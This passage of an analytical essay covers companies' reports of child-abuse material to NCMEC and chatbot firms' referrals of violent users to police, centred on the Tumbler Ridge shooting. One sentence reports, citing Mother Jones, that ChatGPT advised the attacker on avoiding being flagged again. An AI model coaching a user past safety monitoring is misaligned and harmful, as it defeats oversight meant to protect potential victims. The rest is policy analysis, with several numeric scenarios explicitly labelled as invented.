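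Meta blames part of the burden on NCMEC. In September 2025 the two organisations introduced a category for sexual messages to children that had no aggravating features, so that these reports would go to police for information only. Meta says it discovered in January 2026 that a coding error at NCMEC was still sending them straight to the task forces, and that fixing it cut the number of non-CSAM reports reaching the task forces by roughly 45%. If Meta's account of NCMEC's error is right, nearly half of those reports reached the task forces because of faulty routing, which no change to the detector would have fixed.

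### Why companies report too much, or too little

Federal law fines a company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report, and largely protects it from lawsuits over the reports it does make. A company that counts only its own costs therefore has reason to report even very unlikely cases, as the cost formula from the discussion of thresholds shows. Suppose, using invented amounts, that a false report costs the company 10 cents and the police $50, and that failing to report a real case does $10,000 worth of harm, all of which the company has to pay for. The company would do best by reporting anything with more than a 0.001% chance of being real. If it also had to pay for police time, the cut-off would be about 500 times higher, at roughly 0.5%.

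But the same arithmetic can produce too few reports. If the company bore only $20 of the $10,000, its own cut-off would also be about 0.5%. If it bore less, it would withhold reports worth the police's time. The law doesn't require companies to search, so a company can also avoid the problem by not searching.

There is some evidence for the incentive. The REPORT Act, passed in May 2024, required platforms to report child sex trafficking and enticement. Platforms sent 8,480 reports of trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC sees this as a more accurate picture of crimes that companies had rarely reported before, while Meta says a surge in its enticement reports made them hard for police to sort, and both can be right. Amazon's wish to avoid missing anything is also consistent with the incentive.

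The law can't be the whole explanation, however, because companies under the same law behave very differently. Other AI developers that scanned training data sent NCMEC very few reports, and those reports had usable details. The duty to report also doesn't explain why the share of Grindr's reports with a location fell from 35% in 2024 to 4% in 2025. Sinha's defence is therefore only partly convincing. The law encourages companies to report doubtful cases, but it doesn't stop them from checking a match or including the details they hold.

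### What European police found relevant

Some European police forces record how many of these reports are useful, but they use different measures. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and classed 106,353 (52%) as relevant under German criminal law. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, obtained figures for the 4,192 reports that Irish police received in 2020. Police confirmed 852 (20%) as child abuse material and found that 471 (11%) were not.

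The German and Irish figures measure different things, so they don't show that reports to Germany were more than twice as accurate. Germany's test is whether the content may be criminal, which can include more than abuse images. A report that fails this test may still describe something illegal in the United States. In Ireland, more than two-thirds of the reports fell into neither group, and 64% of the rest were real. Neither country's figure measures how many reports led to an arrest or a rescued child.

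Companies' permission to scan private messages in the European Union has depended on a temporary exemption from its privacy rules. Lawmakers adopted the exemption in 2021 and in 2024 extended it to 3 April 2026. Scanning after that date needs a further extension or another legal basis. The European Commission proposed a permanent law in 2022 that would have let authorities order companies to scan. In November 2025 the member states' governments agreed on a negotiating position that kept scanning voluntary, but a permanent law also needs the European Parliament's agreement.

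The exemption exists because Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU when the privacy rules began to cover messaging services in December 2020. NCMEC's reports about EU users then fell by 58% in 18 weeks, and there is no reason to think that abuse also fell.

### A father in San Francisco

In February 2021, a San Francisco father noticed that his young son's penis was swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, the parents sent them, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. Google disabled the father's account two days after the photographs were taken. Kashmir Hill reported the case in *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor. Google Flagged Him as a Criminal* (The New York Times, 2022), identifying the father only as Mark.

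Mark's phone had copied the pictures to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them. Google reported him, and San Francisco police obtained warrants for his internet records and everything in his Google account, including his searches, messages and location history. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but couldn't tell Mark by phone or email because Google had shut off both.

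Mark lost his phone number and more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs. He appealed and later offered the police report that cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account. A lawyer would have cost about $7,000, so he decided not to sue.

Google told Hill that its staff review flagged images before reporting them, so a human check did not prevent this mistake. A reviewer who sees only the picture may be unable to tell a medical photograph from an abusive one. The message to the doctor would have settled the matter, or a chance for the father to explain before he lost the account. Hill reports that NCMEC had counted Mark's son among the 4,260 potential new victims it alerted authorities to in 2021, so the error also got into the statistics.

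### Why OpenAI's counts rose

OpenAI's reports to NCMEC have risen very quickly. Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* gives the figures for early 2024. The later figures come from OpenAI, most recently in *Trust & transparency*.

| Period | Reports | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
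| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

Between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, the company's reports rose 79-fold, while the pieces of content they covered rose 23-fold. The average report covered more than three pieces of content in the first period and about one in the second. At the earlier ratio, the 2025 content would have produced about 21,700 reports, so most of the rise in reports comes from a change in how the company grouped content into them.

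Even the content counts don't measure the amount of abuse. OpenAI says it may report one file several times if it appears in different accounts, and it sends supplementary reports on the worst cases. The counts also depend on how many people use the service, whether they can upload images, what the classifiers look for and where the thresholds are. The 69% rise in reports between early 2025 and early 2026 could come from more offenders, more users or better detection. As with OpenAI's referrals to police, a count alone can't show which of these caused it, especially if the company doesn't say when it changes a threshold.

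Report counts can fall for equally uninformative reasons. Souras, also of NCMEC, told a House committee that the number of reports dropped from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024 after Meta began combining reports of the same viral image. NCMEC counted 29.2 million separate incidents in the 2024 reports, so combining reports explains a little over half of the drop.

### Better fields, priorities and feedback

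Pfefferkorn wants NCMEC to replace the single AI box on its reporting form with options that distinguish, for example, a known image in training data from a newly generated one. NCMEC replied that it is modernising the form but that reports will only be as good as the information companies choose to enter. X.AI's reports support NCMEC's point. They became usable after NCMEC raised the problem with X Corp., the company behind the social network X, and X.AI resubmitted all of them with more user details. X.AI must therefore have had at least some of those details from the start.

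That is an argument for a legal minimum on what reports must contain. PACT, a campaign group, says that three bills from 2023 would have required reports to include information that helps police identify and locate children and offenders. One of them, the REPORT Act, became law, but Shehan testified that companies still have no duty to send substantive information. The End OSEAC Coalition, which represents nearly 40 organisations, is urging Congress to pass another, the STOP CSAM Act. Any minimum should depend on the kind of report. A platform can usually supply a user's internet address. A company scanning public web pages may have no user to identify, but it can record where it found the file.

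Police could judge a report better if it also included the method of detection, with the distance for a hash match or the score for a classifier, and whether anyone at the company had viewed the file. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that police had needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched but no employee had viewed. Human review removes false matches and may also spare investigators from getting a warrant.

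Prioritisation saves time only if it doesn't delay urgent cases. Discord plans to combine reports into 12-hour batches to reduce duplicates, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*. In the Louisiana case, police made an arrest within five hours of hearing from NCMEC, so urgent reports would need to bypass the batches. Someone would also have to check a sample of the rest for cases that the software had graded too low. Meta's experience shows how hard it is to decide which reports to escalate. NCMEC criticised it for failing to escalate 11 cases in which a child had mentioned suicide, but Meta says NCMEC had asked it to escalate only the most urgent cases.

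Feedback has produced the quickest results so far, although it took a Senate inquiry. In August 2026 NCMEC told Senator Grassley that all eight companies had significantly improved their reporting. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) lists the changes, which include human review at Amazon and about 7,000 resubmitted reports from Grindr. The list mostly describes new procedures. Police could test the improvement better by recording the outcomes of a random sample of each company's reports and distinguishing false reports from real ones that lacked information.

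Companies that hear only about their bad reports may respond by sending fewer. Roblox is changing its reporting threshold to reduce reports that police can't act on. But NCMEC had also complained that Roblox reported far fewer cases of groups coercing children on its platform into harming themselves than members of the public did. A higher threshold would reduce the unusable reports but could easily lead Roblox to report even fewer of these cases, so it would also need to audit the conversations it decides not to report.

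## Threats of violence flagged in chatbots and school accounts

US law requires platforms to report child abuse material they know about. No similar federal law requires them to report a chatbot user who seems to be planning a murder, so each company decides when to call the police. A violent message is also usually weaker evidence than an abusive image, which normally shows that a crime has happened. The message may be a plan, a story, a joke or an outburst.

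### How companies decide whom to report

OpenAI's process has up to four stages: automated detection, review by trained staff, a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and referral to the police if the company sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI says some signs of danger appear only over a long conversation or across several. Only a small share of cases reach the deeper investigation, and mental-health and behavioural experts help staff with difficult cases.

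OpenAI decides separately whether to ban a user and whether to refer them to the police, and the standards differ. Using ChatGPT to plan or threaten violence is enough for a ban, which may extend to the user's other accounts. OpenAI can restore a banned account on appeal, but it can't undo a police visit. OpenAI's description doesn't list the structured criteria, so outsiders can't check how staff applied them in a particular case.

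Anthropic has described much less. The company monitors chats for threatening phrases and content and passes the more severe ones to human reviewers, according to a Florida arrest report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc’d To The FBI* (2026) reports that the company has also said it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process". Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. That wording sets no minimum probability of harm, so the reviewers set the threshold.

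### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the case and some urged managers to contact Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The company banned the account but did not refer it to police, because it saw no "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

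According to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, Mother Jones later reported that she had used the banned account to discuss attacking a famous shopping mall. If so, she had already named a possible target.

She then used a second account. OpenAI has software meant to recognise banned users who return, but says it discovered this account only after her name became public. According to Mother Jones, ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid being flagged again. The magazine's reporter has asked OpenAI whether its software ever flagged the second account, but has not received an answer (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). The answer matters because a better classifier could help if the software missed the account, but not if reviewers dismissed a correct alert.

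On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at her former school, and then herself. About 25 other people were hurt.

Two weeks later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canadian ministers that the company had made its referral criteria more flexible. The new criteria can cover users who pose a risk of imminent violence even if they don't discuss its target, means and timing. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds OpenAI's software uses.

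O'Leary dated the work with outside experts on these criteria to "several months ago", so some of the changes may have come before the killings. If they did, rechecking recently banned accounts might have brought this one up again. OpenAI has since reviewed past cases, according to the office of Canada's AI minister. Any organisation that lowers a threshold could also review the cases it has already rejected.

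In late April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in an open letter. On 29 April, victims and their families filed seven lawsuits against him and the company in San Francisco, according to Newsmax's *Florida AG, Canada Suits Target ChatGPT After Mass Shootings* (2026). Another 30 people who were present at the shooting sued on 2 September, and British Columbia's government sued on 21 September.

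The September complaints by people at the school allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and that its public-affairs team overruled them. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's strategy chief, denied this and said the public-affairs chief had no part in the decision. The courts have not settled the dispute.

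### What one missed case can show

The software had flagged the account and people had read the messages, so a more sensitive classifier would not have changed the decision of June 2025. What went wrong after the flag is still in dispute. OpenAI says the case fell below its threshold, which suggests changing the criteria. Marc Miller, a Canadian minister, says in Global News' *B.C. calls social media ban for kids ‘promising’* (2026) that the company had a protocol and "just made an egregious human error". If the lawsuits are right that managers overruled the investigators, looser criteria would help only if managers followed them.

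The requirement that a threat be imminent is itself a problem. The attack came eight months after the ban, which few people would call imminent. A company that applied the word strictly would have been right not to refer her, even if it thought she was dangerous.

We can't set the threshold for referring users to police from one missed case, because we also need to know how many similar users harmed no one. Suppose OpenAI had banned 1,000 users for comparable conversations without referring them, and one later killed people. The risk for each user would have been 0.1%. With only 20 such users, it would have been 5%. If a missed attacker is as bad as 1,000 needless police visits, the rule used earlier puts the threshold at about 0.1%. Referring the 1,000 would then be borderline, and referring the 20 would be clearly right. OpenAI could count these accounts, but it hasn't published a number.

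It is also uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) said afterwards officers had visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had once seized guns, which they later returned to their owner. A report from OpenAI might have led police to see that history as much more serious, or only to make another visit that changed nothing.

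After the shooting, OpenAI told reporters that the opposite error, making too many referrals, can also do harm because officers who arrive unannounced can distress young people and their families. The armed police response to a bag of crisps at Kenwood High School shows that the risk is real. But the harm depends partly on how police respond. A referral that states clearly what the user wrote and what the company doesn't know might lead to a phone call or a visit with a mental-health worker instead of officers with guns drawn.

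### About 200 referrals among 1.2 billion users

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to police in the third quarter. The announcement gave no breakdown by outcome or place and no figure for an earlier quarter, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, so this is roughly one referral for every six million weekly users. More people use the service over a quarter than in any one week, so the rate per quarterly user is lower.

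That could be about right, or it could mean the company misses nearly every real threat. Calculating precision would require the number of referrals that police confirmed as serious. Calculating sensitivity would require the number of real threats that OpenAI never referred, including any its software missed, and missed threats usually stay hidden. The number of conversations flagged and reviewed would at least show how selective the staff are. OpenAI has published none of these figures.

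OpenAI's regular transparency figures list 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026, but these were government requests for a user's data. Anthropic's report for the second half of 2025 lists no such requests, and it doesn't count cases the company reported on its own initiative.

We also can't estimate one company's sensitivity from the known attacks. According to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*, Britain's inquiry into the 2024 murder of three girls at a dance class heard of more than 30 cases in which attackers had used AI tools, involving eleven different models. We would need to know which of the attackers had revealed a threat to that company's chatbot and which of those the company had reported.

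OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. The report will be far more informative than another total if it includes the number of cases at each stage and police conclusions about even a sample of the referrals.

### Two hypothetical scenarios for a lower threshold

Suppose OpenAI loosened its criteria until it made 2,000 referrals a quarter instead of 200. Whether this would be an improvement depends on who the extra 1,800 people are. All the numbers in the two scenarios below are invented. In both, police prevent half of the attacks that referred users would otherwise commit, and 1 in 10,000 visits to harmless people ends with officers seriously injuring someone.

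| | Scenario A: attackers cluster just below the old threshold | Scenario B: attackers' chats look like many others |
|---|---|---|
| Extra referrals a year | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Share who would attack | 1% | 0.01% |
| Attacks prevented a year | 36 | 0.36 |
| Innocent people seriously injured a year | about 0.7 | about 0.7 |

In scenario A, every 200 extra referrals prevent one attack, and the lower threshold is clearly worthwhile. In scenario B, preventing one attack takes 20,000 extra referrals. Police would prevent one attack about every three years and injure an innocent person about twice as often. Some people would still accept that trade-off because a single attack can kill many people, but they would also have to weigh more than 7,000 frightening and pointless visits a year.

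The announced total would be the same in both scenarios. To find out which is closer to the truth, the company could ask outside experts to assess a random sample of cases just below the current threshold, and police could check whether the users in the sample later came to their attention.

The demand on police time is a weak objection to a change of this size. Even if each referral took ten officer-hours, 7,200 referrals a year would occupy about 35 full-time officers across many countries.

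### Arrests after reports about chatbot users

The table lists five police cases from 2026 that began with messages to a chatbot.

| Messages sent | Place and chatbot | Alleged threat | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Florida, ChatGPT | To kill an ex-girlfriend | Guilty plea, eight years' probation |
| 11 August | San Antonio, Claude | Shooting at a nearby elementary school | Arrest on a felony charge |
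| 14 August | San Francisco, Claude | Against Anthropic's chief executive | No arrest or charge by early September |
| 26 September | Florida, Claude | Shooting at a sheriff's office | Felony charge |
| 24 November | Namyangju, South Korea, Claude | Bombing Anthropic's headquarters | Search found no explosives |

The companies made the original report in four of these cases. In San Antonio the FBI alerted local police, but it is unclear who told the FBI.

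An arrest for a threat does not prove that an attack was coming. Florida's law makes the written threat itself a crime, so prosecutors don't have to show that the writer had a plan. The woman accused in September denied any real intention to attack, according to RMF24's Polish news report *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*. Investigators say she mentioned a new gun in a message the next day, which could make the threat more credible but does not prove that she intended to attack. The man who pleaded guilty admitted making threats to kill, but his plea does not establish whether he would have acted on them.

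The Korean case also doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong to report the man. He told officers that he was angry with Claude's answers and had sworn at it as a joke, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026). Police judged him harmless only after going to his home, which Anthropic could not do. Police were still considering whether a threat made only to a chatbot could be a crime. Florida's law covers only threats that another person could view, and a private conversation may qualify because the company's reviewers can read it.

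These cases can't be used to estimate precision, because arrests are much more likely to reach the news than referrals that end with a phone call. They do show how slow the process can be. Anthropic told San Francisco police about the August threat four days after the user wrote it. In the Korean case, it reportedly contacted the FBI at once, but officers reached the man's door eight days after the messages. If either user had been about to attack, the police would probably have been too late. Reports this slow are better suited to users who may be dangerous for weeks or months, but requiring a threat to be imminent before reporting it can exclude those users.

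Two of the three users whom Anthropic reported had threatened the company or its chief executive. A company may be better at judging threats against itself because it knows its buildings and staff, but as the target it also has more reason to err on the side of reporting.

### Monitoring of school accounts

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices for signs of danger. The vendors publish little about how often their alerts are wrong, but some districts keep their own counts. Lurye (2025), of the Associated Press, used public-records requests to obtain several of these counts for *Students have been called to the office*.

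In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework, though a "non-issue" may be a correct detection that needed no response. The officials thought the other roughly 400 alerts deserved attention, a much larger share than in the running example. Gaggle's staff screen alerts before schools see them, and the software flags fairly common problems, such as self-harm and bullying, as well as planned violence. The Lawrence figures are therefore weak evidence of how well it detects a future attacker.

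In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under the state's mental-health law. Some of those may have saved a child's life and others may have been traumatic mistakes, but the count doesn't show how many of each there were.

In the worst case in Lurye's report, a school's software correctly flagged an offensive joke that a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee had made to friends in an online chat. Police arrested her that morning. Her mother says they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Tennessee requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so teachers had little room to decide it was a joke. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have used the incident to teach her something instead of involving the police.

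Schools can usually respond more gently than a chatbot company, because they know who the student is and a counsellor can talk to the child the same day. A fairly low alert threshold is therefore reasonable in schools, as long as the alert goes to the counsellor first.

### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

A mistaken message to a parent usually does less harm than a mistaken police visit, so a company can justify contacting a parent on weaker evidence. A parent may also be able to check things a reviewer can't, such as whether a teenager has access to a gun.

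OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, three months after the Tumbler Ridge ban. Parents who link their account to a teenager's cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. In July 2026 the company also began notifying parents when it deactivates a linked teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence.

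These alerts reach only parents who have linked accounts, and a teenager can open another account. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically moved users it estimates to be under 18 into a restricted version of ChatGPT (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). It has not said how often the estimate is wrong. Parents can also be in danger, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker's mother was one of her first victims, so an alert about violence should probably include advice on when to call the police.

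OpenAI said in April 2026 that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, who would be notified when the user may need support. The former dispatcher who wrote for Police1 similarly suggests a safety profile in which users volunteer their address, phone number and emergency contacts. The dispatcher also proposes that the chatbot offer to connect the user to a crisis counsellor, who would decide whether to calm the person down, send a mobile crisis team or call the emergency services. These ideas are promising for people who are thinking of suicide and want help, but someone planning an attack is unlikely to sign up.

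OpenAI is also introducing measures that don't involve third parties. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if the user seems to be fixating on violence, and the company may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. A mistake does the user little harm, so the threshold can be low. But ending the chat doesn't alert anyone who could help, and a determined user can continue elsewhere, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did with her second account.

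### The case for and against compulsory reporting

Supporters of a legal duty to report threats argue that companies shouldn't set and judge their own standards. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, complained to Bond that nobody examines the companies' safety systems except those who profit from the technology. British Columbia's former attorney general Niki Sharma wants a single national threshold for reporting credible threats and plans for harm. Such a rule would let a regulator ask why a company hadn't reported a case. If the lawsuits' account of OpenAI is right, it would also protect investigators from managers who worry about publicity.

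The usual objection to requiring a report of every disturbing conversation is that it would overwhelm police. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, makes this objection and argues that the rule would also threaten privacy, although he criticises secret thresholds too. If 1 in 100,000 weekly ChatGPT users wrote something disturbing each week, the rule would produce about 624,000 reports a year. At ten officer-hours each, they would occupy 3,000 full-time officers.

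A YouTube executive made a similar argument when he told the Southport Inquiry that reporting every piece of hate speech the company removes would be impractical, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. That is plausible, but most hate speech contains no specific threat, so his argument has little bearing on a duty to report only credible threats. Under that duty, companies would have to judge what is credible, and a company that risks a penalty only for staying silent will tend to report doubtful cases, as some platforms seem to do under the child-abuse law. If the duty covers only what a company knows, it also gives the company a reason to look less carefully.

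Even accurate reports raise privacy concerns, because someone has to read private conversations to produce them. The woman charged in Florida said she had used Claude as a diary. People also tell chatbots about violent thoughts that frighten them and that they don't intend to act on. If they expect a police visit, they may stop looking for help or hide what they mean. The software would then detect less, which might go unnoticed if the number of referrals stayed steady.

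The best evidence on this kind of deterrence comes from psychotherapy. After the California Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Tarasoff v. Regents*, many American states required therapists to act if a patient threatened someone. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared states that adopted such laws at different times and estimated that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by 5%. Patients may have avoided treatment or hidden their thoughts, and therapists may have avoided violent patients. One comparison between states isn't conclusive, because homicide rates change for many reasons, and people may not treat a chatbot like a therapist. But the result is a good reason not to assume that more reporting always reduces violence.

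Chatbot companies already report some users, so some people may be deterred from speaking openly even without a new law. Whether a legal duty to report would deter many more probably depends on how broad the duty is and how police treat the people reported. Users would have less reason to stay silent if the law sent most cases to a trained threat-assessment team, which could involve a doctor or relative first, than if it sent them to patrol officers.

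### Proposals in Canada and elsewhere

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. It would require AI companies to reduce the risk of harmful chatbot content, including content that encourages violence, and to have protocols for users in crisis. Chatbots would have to interrupt some conversations and direct the user to human help. Companies would have to publish safety plans with evidence that their measures work, and a new Digital Safety Commission would oversee them.

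The bill does not require anyone to inform the police. When he introduced it, Miller called such a duty "a different step" and pointed out that OpenAI already had a reporting protocol. Sharma replied that the bill fell short of the national threshold her province had asked for. A duty to publish evidence could still improve reporting indirectly if the regulator asked for the numbers of cases flagged, reviewed and referred. However, the government expects to need 18 months to set up the regulator after the bill passes, according to Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*.

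In September, Sharma also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make it easier to hold AI companies and their staff responsible. The justice minister's office replied that existing criminal law already applies to technology companies. Robert Diab, a law professor, agrees that no change is needed, because the duties in Bill C-34 would make such cases easier to argue, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). The bill was still before Parliament at the end of that month. Prime Minister Mark Carney said only that members would address AI safety during the session. British Columbia's government then lost an election. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) reports that in November Sharma urged the incoming premier to continue the lawsuit and the campaign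 for a new criminal law.

In the United States, courts may set a standard before lawmakers do. OpenAI faces the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits and a suit that Florida filed in June 2026, in which the state has asked a judge for a temporary injunction. Florida's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. That investigation concerns the chatbot's answers. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs also claim that OpenAI should have warned the police. A ruling in their favour could push every chatbot company to report more without defining how much more they should report.

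In the European Union, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act already requires hosting services, which store content that users supply, to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of anything that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Suspicion is a much lower bar than "imminent and credible". But lawmakers wrote the rule with websites and social networks in mind, and it is debatable how far it applies to private conversations with a chatbot.
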